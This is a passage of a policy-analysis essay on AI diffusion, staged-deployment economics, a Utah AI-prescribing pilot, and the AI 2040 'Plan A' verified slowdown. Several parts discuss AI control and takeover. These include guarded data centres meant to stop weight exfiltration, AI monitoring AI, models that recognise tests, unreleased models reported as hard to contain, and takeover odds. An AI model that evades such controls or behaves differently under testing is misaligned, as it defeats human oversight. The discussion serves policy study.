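Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. At each stage, human effort combines with the output of the stage before, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. To see what that implies, give code and human effort equal weight (an assumption for illustration) and start both at 1. If the amount of code rises to *c* and human effort stays the same, output is

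(½ × *c*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. People still have to review the changes and decide what to ship.

This is good but incomplete evidence for bottlenecks. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and it can measure quality only indirectly. Quartz (2026) also points out that code may ship weeks or months after somebody writes it, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so part of the gap may be due to delay.

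*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the delay at a single software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within twelve months. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

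Output per developer nearly doubled, but only in the tenth month. The announcement had little visible effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept growing with practice. After strictly controlling for other month-to-month changes, He and colleagues attribute to AI an increase of about 50%. The gain was larger in newer code and barely present in old code. The firm paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments, so the researchers treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

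Reviewers took on the extra work. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and more of them approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat.

Both studies support the claim that later stages limit earlier ones, but they give much less support to the claim that diffusion will take decades. Ten months is a long time to wait after an announcement, but it is far less than forty years, and the company relieved its bottleneck partly by automating it. If AI can also take over review, testing and release, the bottlenecks will move or disappear. But software is the easiest case, since a hospital can't undo a bad treatment the way a programmer can undo a bad change.

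### Progress that needs no wider adoption

A frontier developer can train a model, build a research tool around it and give it to its own staff without waiting for anyone else to adapt. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns this kind of internal adoption, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 did not depend on wider adoption either.

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden capability gains. They suggest that planners revise their slow-timeline assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete several-week software projects on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan have made a partial concession about long projects in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's report that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised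 the company for withholding the code and logs, and noted that its "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

Laboratories presumably have weak links too, because somebody has to judge the results of experiments. So the diffusion argument could still hold for wages and GDP even if research became much faster.

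Slow diffusion offers far less protection against misuse, because a lone attacker can use a capable model without the reorganisation a factory needs. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had praised their economic argument and then asked what would happen if it was wrong, they explain that their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. The coding studies have no bearing on that, so the evidence on slow diffusion does not by itself give a government reason to adopt the whole policy mix.

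Slow diffusion may even weaken the case for resilience, because defences have to diffuse too. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They also say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which leaves these institutions little time to protect themselves.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws its best reply from the history of software security. Programs that search software for flaws have long worked at a scale people can't match, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The paper acknowledges that the internet's early years were painful, with fifteen-year-olds taking down major websites. A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder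 to get. This is a decent case for spending on defence, but it doesn't show that the spending would work in time. The paper itself says that American governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

### What the authors have kept and changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the four-stage argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is a reply to Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In it, they argued that making a product available to millions of people is different from diffusion, because almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. They conceded that instant access to new capabilities had probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that they should have been clearer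 about resilience to everyday harms as well as catastrophes.

Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has moved further. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that even if it happened it would not produce superintelligence, because obstacles outside the AI itself would remain. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026 this exception was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

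Kapoor and Narayanan have also softened on restrictions. Their 2025 essay listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. In their May 2026 reply, they call chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They still oppose licensing and bans on open weights. They now ask anyone who wants emergency powers over AI to say where those powers would stop, and cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

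In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study both the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of transformation, and they say resilience "must become central".

The 2025 advice to be ready to change course matters more now, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what measurement should lead a government to stop encouraging open releases. Governments could use the threshold that Sarma and colleagues propose, but companies would have to supply the figures, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that follows their advice would do well to require those figures before it encourages the release of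 the most capable models.

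## Staged deployment in economic models and in practice

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to deploy AI in stages voluntarily. Even if they are right, it matters how quickly the stages follow one another and whether companies would choose a pace that suits everyone else. Economists have built three models of this problem, with seemingly contradictory results. Depending on the model, the best policy is slow adoption, fast adoption or a compulsory small trial. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

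### When evidence comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, the sectors that can go back to the old technology do so at once, and the rest suffer the damage permanently.

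| Quantity | Symbol | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the old technology | *g*ₒ | 2% a year |
| Growth rate of the new technology | *g*ₙ | 2.6% or 3.8% a year |
| Belief that a disaster is coming | *μ* | 20% at the start |
| Arrival rate of the disaster, if one is coming | *λ* | 5% a year (an average wait of 20 years) |
| Chance that a sector cannot switch back | *η* | 50% |
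| Yearly damage, as a multiple of the sector's output | *δ* | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| Discount rate | *ρ* | 4% a year |

Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting belief at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser disasters too.

They assume that damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, so more productive AI does more harm when people misuse it. They also assume that evidence arrives with time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming. With the values above, it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years, 5% after 30 and 3% after 40.

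A sector should switch when its yearly gain is larger than its expected yearly loss. Let *O* and *N* be the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology. If both suit the sector equally well, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [ *O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ].

The left side is the extra output. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the sector's loss in that case, which is the future output of the old technology plus all future damage beyond what the new technology still produces. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* converts a yearly amount that grows at rate *g* into its value today.

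In this model, delay is worthwhile only because some mistakes can't be reversed. If every use were reversible, *η* would be zero, so the right side would be zero too, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

When the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, no sector should adopt it until about year 18, and the least dangerous sectors should go first. The formula gives adoption of 3% in year 20, 29% in year 30 and 78% in year 40. Adoption speeds up because the danger worth accepting in the next sector is roughly inversely proportional to the probability assigned to a disaster. That probability shrinks by almost the same percentage every year, so the acceptable danger grows faster and faster. However, in their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that if sectors differ in how much they gain rather than in how much harm they could do, learning tends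 to make adoption slow down over time.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The figures below follow from the condition above for a sector in year 30 where a disaster would cause yearly damage worth twice the sector's output. The old technology's output is set to 1.

| | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from switching | 0.20 | 0.72 |
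| Loss if disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back | 136 | 908 |
| Yearly chance of that | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Expected yearly loss | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Best choice | Switch | Wait |

Faster growth more than triples the gain, but it multiplies the possible loss by nearly seven, because the damage grows along with the technology. Faster growth also makes waiting less of a sacrifice, because a few years' delay at the beginning gives up little compared with enormous benefits in the distant future.

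At 3.8% growth, the first sectors should switch around year 9, half as long a wait as at 2.6%, because the benefits soon become large. But from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using the faster technology than at 2.6%, and full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of a little over 40.

These dates are not very reliable. Much of the effect comes from *ρ* − *g*ₙ, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is 1.4 percentage points in one case and 0.2 in the other. A permanent loss therefore counts as about 71 years' worth of damage in the first case and 500 in the second. If growth reached 4%, the gap would be zero and the sums would become infinite, so Acemoglu and Lensman have to rule that case out. A takeoff that doubled world output within a year would be far outside their model's range.

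The direction of the effect also depends on how large the damage is and whether it grows with productivity. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They think most of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its capabilities. This seems right for cyberattacks and pathogen design. But if defenders gain as much from better AI as attackers do, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect for software, the net damage could grow much more slowly than AI's capabilities.

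The time to full adoption depends even more on how quickly dangers become apparent than on the growth rate. If *λ* is 50%, so that a disaster, if one were coming, would arrive after two years on average instead of twenty, the same calculation gives full adoption after about eleven and a half years at the slower growth rate and thirteen at the faster one. A government that can find hidden dangers sooner, for example by paying for better tests, could shorten the wait by decades and would have much less reason to worry about which growth rate is correct.

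Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too fast, because each counts only the damage it would suffer itself. The wrong sectors might also adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax could correct this if the government knew how much damage each sector might do. A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. They therefore suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while high-damage sectors wait until a set date. They see a similar idea in the EU's AI Act, which regulates uses such as critical infrastructure and hiring more heavily.

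### When only use reveals the harm

Some harms may never appear unless people use the technology. Laboratory tests can check whether a tutoring program gives correct answers, but they can't easily show how it affects students' motivation once the whole class uses it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes this its central assumption. In its model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

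Suppose, for illustration, that there are two periods, and that the second counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 28% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. Adoption then loses 0.12 per period on average (1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12), so it would not be worthwhile without a way to learn whether the technology is harmful.

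If adoption is reversible, the best choice is to adopt everywhere at once. Society accepts the expected loss of 0.12 in the first period and finds out whether the technology is harmful. Everyone stops if it is harmful, but there is a 72% chance that it isn't and everyone keeps the benefit. The total is −0.12 + 0.9 × 0.72, or about +0.53. Waiting would be worth nothing, because no evidence would arrive.

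If adoption is irreversible, full adoption means an expected loss in both periods and is worth −0.23. Starting with about 42% of the economy is better, with a value of +0.03. That much use gives a fair chance of discovering the harm and leaves more than half the economy free to avoid it. So even when adoption is irreversible, a pessimist should adopt more than they would without the chance to learn.

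With the reversible figures, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 39%. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, the limit would fall below 2%. The argument for speed therefore holds only if the harms are moderate as well as reversible. Gans mostly has such harms in mind, including job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity.

He also finds that spending on defences partly replaces this kind of learning. Better cybersecurity makes an experiment less harmful, but it also leaves less harm to discover and avoid. When adoption is reversible, the second effect is larger, so a government that follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on resilience has less need to speed up adoption to learn from it.

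In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans calls for more small-scale experiments that identify harms while the damage can still be limited. He prefers these experiments, which are close to staged deployment, to a pause in development, and he does not recommend releasing everything and watching what happens. His formal model favours full adoption in the reversible case partly because, in the model, a trial covering 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of discovering the harm, whereas many real trials have a far higher chance.

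### Why a tax is not enough

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that small trials can be very informative. In their model, a single developer can sell an AI system to everybody immediately or first test it on a limited number of users. The chance of learning something rises steeply with the first users and then levels off. The developer is also more optimistic about the risks than society is, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

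Economists usually answer this sort of problem with a tax equal to the harm a company does to others, which makes the company behave as if the harm were its own. An example shows why that fails here. Suppose each user of a system gains 10 and does either 0 or 30 of harm to other people. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects harm of 15 per user and wants a trial first. The developer thinks the chance of harm is 10%, so it expects harm of 3 per user.

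If a tax makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay 3 per user and earn 10, so it releases the system to everybody, even though the regulator expects a loss. Such a tax, like legal liability, would work if the developer and the regulator had the same beliefs.

The regulator could instead charge 15 per user in advance. This stops the immediate release, but the developer then runs too large a trial. The developer estimates a 90% chance that the trial will clear the system for sale, while the regulator estimates 50%, so information is worth 1.8 times as much to the developer. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of testers, the developer will choose a trial more than three times as large as the regulator would. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more. But it can't tell which developers are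 optimistic, and any developer it asked would claim to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise, it limits the system to a trial with a fixed maximum number of users, often called a sandbox. In the second stage, the regulator looks at the results and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

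The rule works because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, and none bears the whole harm. Each therefore wants a trial at least as large as the regulator allows, so they all choose the maximum. The regulator can set that maximum from its own beliefs without knowing theirs. The rule still works if developers have limited liability and can't pay for a catastrophe, whereas a tax on harm already done becomes much less effective.

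Regulators have experience with similar arrangements. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015 and that more than 50 regulators have followed. Developers also sometimes limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a restricted group to learn about the risks, which Guerreiro and colleagues present as a real example of the testing in their economic model.

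Guerreiro and colleagues call the two-stage rule optimal, but they judge this by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will block useful systems, and only evidence from the trial can correct the mistake. They accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that liability for harm beats advance restrictions in many situations. The choice between a tax and a trial thus depends on how far the regulator trusts developers' judgement of risks to other people.

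### How evidence arrives, and whether use is reversible

In the economic models, the recommended speed of deployment depends mainly on the source of the evidence, and it differs even between models with the same level of danger.

| | Source of evidence about harm | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time, whatever the level of use | Adopt as soon as the new technology is better | Adopt gradually, least dangerous sectors first |
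| Gans | Use, in proportion to its extent | Adopt widely at once, unless harm is too likely or too large | Adopt fully, partly or not at all, depending on the chance of harm |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use by a small group | Release if expected harm is low, otherwise test first and then decide | Allow or forbid once, by expected benefit and harm |

In the bottom right-hand cell, Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to run a trial. That assumption is too strong, because even if one hospital can't undo its use of a system, other hospitals can learn from its experience. Gans's 42% is a better guide for such cases. Publishing a model's weights is different, because it leaves no later stage to control.

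A single AI system can fall under all three assumptions, since it can do several kinds of harm. A small trial can quickly provide evidence about wrong medical advice. Effects on schooling or politics may appear only after millions of people have used a system for years. Rare, deliberate misuse is hard to detect in any trial. If one user in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has a 0.1% chance of including such a person, and a trial with 100,000 still has less than a 10% chance. Regulators learn more about that danger from experts who try to misuse the model before release than from ordinary customers.

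None of the three models includes an AI that recognises a test, so they all implicitly assume that alignment is fairly easy.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 the American state of Utah began a trial that fits the assumptions of Guerreiro and colleagues unusually well. The state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, a physician's supervision loosens in three steps:

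- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample of the decisions every week.

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts one year (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). Utah approved it together with two other pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

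Most mistakes with an acne cream are visible within weeks, and a patient can usually stop using the cream. The physician's review produces information even if no patient is harmed. It also makes the first stage almost as safe as ordinary treatment, because the AI can't yet act alone. The stages therefore limit both what the AI may do without permission and how many people are exposed to it.

The trial can still miss uncommon errors. If physicians found no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions without one, it could still be about 0.6%. At those rates, a clean record would happen about one time in twenty. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne but would be far too high for a drug that can kill, so a state that extended the scheme to more dangerous medicines would need longer stages.

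The steps that Bruce describes also depend on the number of patients. A patient count guarantees that somebody has looked at a certain amount of evidence, but it doesn't determine what happens if the evidence is bad. To follow the two-stage rule fully, a regulator would add a standard, such as a maximum error rate, and withdraw the system if it failed to meet it.

If AI progress slows, a trial like this does little harm, since patients wait a few months longer for a convenient service. If progress continues, the trial is still useful, but the company may want to replace the AI model halfway through, and the results would then apply to a system that patients no longer use. A regulator could require each new version to repeat the first 100 prescriptions, which is practical if versions change once a year. If they change monthly, the system might never leave the first stage, or the regulator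 would have to trust that each version is at least as safe as the last.

### Models that stay inside the company

On a takeoff trajectory, the more serious problem is that staged public release doesn't restrain AI models that only their developer uses. All three economic models assume that harm comes only from adoption, so withholding a system is always safe. That is a reasonable simplification for an acne service, but not for a model that can do AI research, because the developer can use it to build a more capable successor without selling either.

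Suppose a regulator approves a small public trial in March and reviews the results in September. If the developer's internal models have advanced two generations in the meantime, the regulator will have careful evidence about a system two generations behind the most powerful one in existence. Even a trial that went as planned could therefore provide almost no evidence about the main danger.

This problem already arises in practice. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies doubt their strongest internal models can ever be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources, who describe models far more capable than anything the companies have released and hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models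 for internal use only, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

Keeping a model internal is staged deployment with no outside users. It would protect the public from customers who want to misuse the model, but it wouldn't help if the developer itself can't control the model, and the company could still use the model to speed up its research. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how serious the control problems are.

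Strict rules for public release could increase reliance on internal use, because a company that can't sell its best model can still profit from the research the model does. The lost sales would leave the company with less money for chips, so the net effect on the pace of progress is unclear. It is more predictable that the public would know less about what the strongest models can do, because fewer people outside the company would have used them.

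A government could try to extend the two-stage rule from customers to the company's own staff. It might limit how many copies of a new model employees may run, what systems those copies can reach, and whether they may help train a successor, then relax each limit as evidence comes in. But the rule depends on a regulator that sees the trial results and can order a withdrawal, and a regulator can do neither for a model it doesn't know exists. Developers would first have to report their internal models, and inspectors would have to be able to check the reports.

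Even then, time would be short. Utah can wait a year for its results because acne treatment will change little in that time. But if a developer's models improved substantially every month, a six-week internal trial would be too slow unless the developer also paused training its next model until the trial ended.

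## Strict controls for a fast takeoff: the AI 2040 plan and its rivals

A developer that stops training to wait for test results will fall behind any rival that keeps going, and a country that stops alone has the same problem. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a fictional history of the years 2027 to 2040, proposed a way for the United States and China to slow down together. Its six authors, led by Thomas Larsen and including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, call their recommended course Plan A. They think governments probably won't adopt it, but they predict it would have the effects they describe if governments did.

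According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence in this scenario would arrive in 2030 without intervention, and Plan A delays it to 2040. The group also assumes a fast takeoff and that alignment is hard but solvable. It expects companies racing at full speed to lose control of their systems, but thinks a decade of careful work, with help from expert-level AI, might be enough to solve alignment. On Martin and colleagues' grid, this is a short timeline with moderate alignment difficulty, where they were torn between a race and a moratorium. Plan A is neither, because the two countries keep developing AI, but slowly and under each other's inspection.

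### From declarations to a ceiling

The agreement uses crude measures in its first year so that it can start quickly. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the American president proposing a deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States would do with a monopoly on superintelligence. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) declare their purchases, and chip factories declare their sales, so analysts can compare the lists. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute. They can't trace about 1% of sales. Satellite images reveal half of that, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

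Meanwhile all new training stops. People can keep using existing models, but each country fits the other's data centres with devices that detect training. Most other countries join during the year.

Research resumes in 2030 under a limit on how capable models may become. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. By 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop raising the ceiling. Until then they rely on "control", which means keeping AI where it couldn't do serious damage even if it were misaligned. The systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AI from other companies monitors them. Researchers then use the expert-level systems to work on alignment,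 and development continues in 2040 if they have succeeded. The plan would extend the pause if alignment took longer, and would set the ceiling lower if control started to fail sooner.

To discourage cheating, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country can easily destroy the other's. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly argued that any state that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Plan A arranges the targets in advance, so that an attack would destroy chips and kill few people.

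### Why the authors want research to be public

Plan A needs both strict controls and openness, though people debating AI policy often treat them as opposites. Companies must publish almost everything about how they train their models. They keep customers' conversations private and don't release weights, so this is the weaker form of open research.

AI 2040 argues that publishing training methods makes the agreement enforceable, because every laboratory can then check its competitors' methods and raise the alarm about a dangerous shortcut or a model secretly loyal to the company's owner. Publication also removes a common reason for refusing inspection. A government won't normally let a rival's experts near its best algorithms, but it has much less to protect if the algorithms are already public.

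Mandatory publication also gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms, because they can't keep the profit from them. In replies to readers of the announcement, the AI Futures Project treats this as an advantage. It wants most progress to come from larger training runs, which need buildings that inspectors can visit and governments can shut down. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since conceded that publication won't slow algorithmic progress enough by itself and that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulators.

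Because methods are public and the ceiling holds back the leaders, dozens of companies in many countries catch up. Plan A therefore produces the wider competition that antitrust aims for, without a lawsuit. AI 2040 favors this competition because whoever controlled the only superintelligent systems could take over a country.

### What inspectors would have to find

Verification has to show that declared data centres are used only as their owners say, and that nobody is running undeclared ones. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A country determined to cheat might put the remaining 1.5% into a secret project.

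Such a project would be slow. In the authors' example, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. The secret project therefore has about 0.5% as much compute as open research does. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. So if compute changes by a factor of *k*, the speed changes by a factor of about

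*k*^0.7.

With 1/200 of the compute, the project would run at about 1/40 of the speed, taking 40 years to do one year's work. Published algorithms would speed it up, which is presumably why the paper's estimate is shorter, at somewhat over ten years.

Checking the declared data centres may be harder. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. That leaves little margin, because in the scenario the deal comes in 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. AI 2040 calls for governments to act sooner than they do in the story, but if they signed a deal tomorrow, the monitoring equipment would not be ready.

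### Four other plans

*AI 2040* also sketches what would happen if the president chose differently in 2029. Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States seriously attempted it from early that year, and five of the authors gave odds that each would happen. Hamamoto collects the figures:

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
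|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Takeoff here means the progression from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

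Under Plan B, the United States merges its main laboratories into one project under the president and sabotages China's, at first with cyberattacks and later physically. It then uses its larger lead for safety work. AI 2040 says a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, so it could be the better choice if China refused a deal. But it rates Plan B as much worse than Plan A or a halt, even when Plan B goes well, because sabotage could easily lead to war. It also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown.

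Under Plan C, the leading company slows down without an agreement with anyone else while it is still ahead, and uses some of its lead to work on safety. This makes sense only if the company has a real lead and is willing to use it, and the authors expect neither. In the variant C+, the government makes companies slow down through domestic law and uses measures such as export controls to keep China behind. Under Plan D, companies race and spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. None of the authors recommends Plan D, but they think it is the most likely course.

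These figures suggest that moving the United States from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, while moving it to C+ would raise it by 20. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better choice if the same effort would raise its odds at least 43% as much as it would raise those of C+. That is far from certain, because Plan A needs an international treaty and C+ needs only ordinary legislation. The two aims overlap, however, since a country that can inspect its own data centres has some of what it needs to let others inspect them.

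### Halting instead

Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier development. AI 2040 gives no separate odds for it, but calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Its main objection is that a halt would probably collapse before anyone had used the time well. Alexander points to arms control agreements. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

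The authors estimate a 48% chance that even Plan A's deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman cites this figure against them in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the yearly risk is constant, it is about 6.3%, and a halt with the same risk would have only about a 20% chance of lasting 25 years intact. A halt might be more durable than a slowdown, since inspectors can recognise a closed data centre more easily than a forbidden training method, but it would also give governments less in return for waiting.

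In a 2025 report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of losing control of AI, rejected every path except a halt. The alternatives were an American national project, light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI. A national project might stop a rival from imposing its rule on the world, but it could still build misaligned AI and start an arms race. Light regulation would leave companies sacrificing safety to compete, and threats of sabotage could lead to war through miscalculation. Light regulation is close to Plan D, and the other two correspond to parts of Plan B.

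Under MIRI's own proposal, governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later use it to halt frontier development. Plan A would require most of the same inspection. The report acknowledges that current chip security couldn't stop a well-resourced attacker from faking a chip's location.

The disagreement with Plan A is mainly about alignment. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts it would work as written. He expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He still has some hope for trying it, because the evidence it produced might persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. If alignment is at level 8 or above on Martin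 and colleagues' scale, Soares is probably right, because experiments at expert level wouldn't reveal the danger in time.

### If the agreement collapses

Under Plan A, compute keeps growing while the ceiling holds capability down. The resulting hardware overhang would make a collapse more dangerous. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the rule above, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

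If the yearly risk stays at 6.3%, the deal has roughly a 28% chance of failing or running into serious trouble between 2033 and 2040, when the stockpile is most dangerous. More companies could also cheat, because dozens now have the chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Companies must publish even the algorithms that regulators forbid them to use, so a cheat could adopt all of the forbidden ones at once.

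The AI 2040 plan would respond to cheating with mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to return everybody to roughly the amount of compute they had before the deal. Forethought argues that inspectors might need days to notice a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. It adds that the violator could defend its data centres, or copy its best models elsewhere before the centres were destroyed.

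Forethought's strongest point is that a government might decide not to strike. Suppose China catches the United States cheating in the late 2030s. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own, and it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding. That could amount to most of the physical economy on both sides. China would also end up relatively weaker, because each country keeps some older chips in storage. By Forethought's figures, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps either side from attacking, but here the same fear could keep the victim from enforcing the agreement.

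Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI could order the destruction automatically. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. Governments would also be trusting AI with the decision years before they expect to have solved alignment.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If racing is 99% likely to end in extinction, as some people believe, a faster explosion hardly makes things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is supposed to avoid. Forethought also worries that the plan would help China catch up with the United States, which would matter a lot if the deal then failed. Despite these objections, it is sympathetic to Plan A.

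### Whether to limit chips or algorithms

Some critics would reverse the plan by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project expected heavy limits on chip supply to gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Another proposed dismantling the whole supply chain, including the machines that make advanced chips, so that anyone who broke the agreement would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it. One of the plan's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give a cheater a much larger advantage if nobody else had any.

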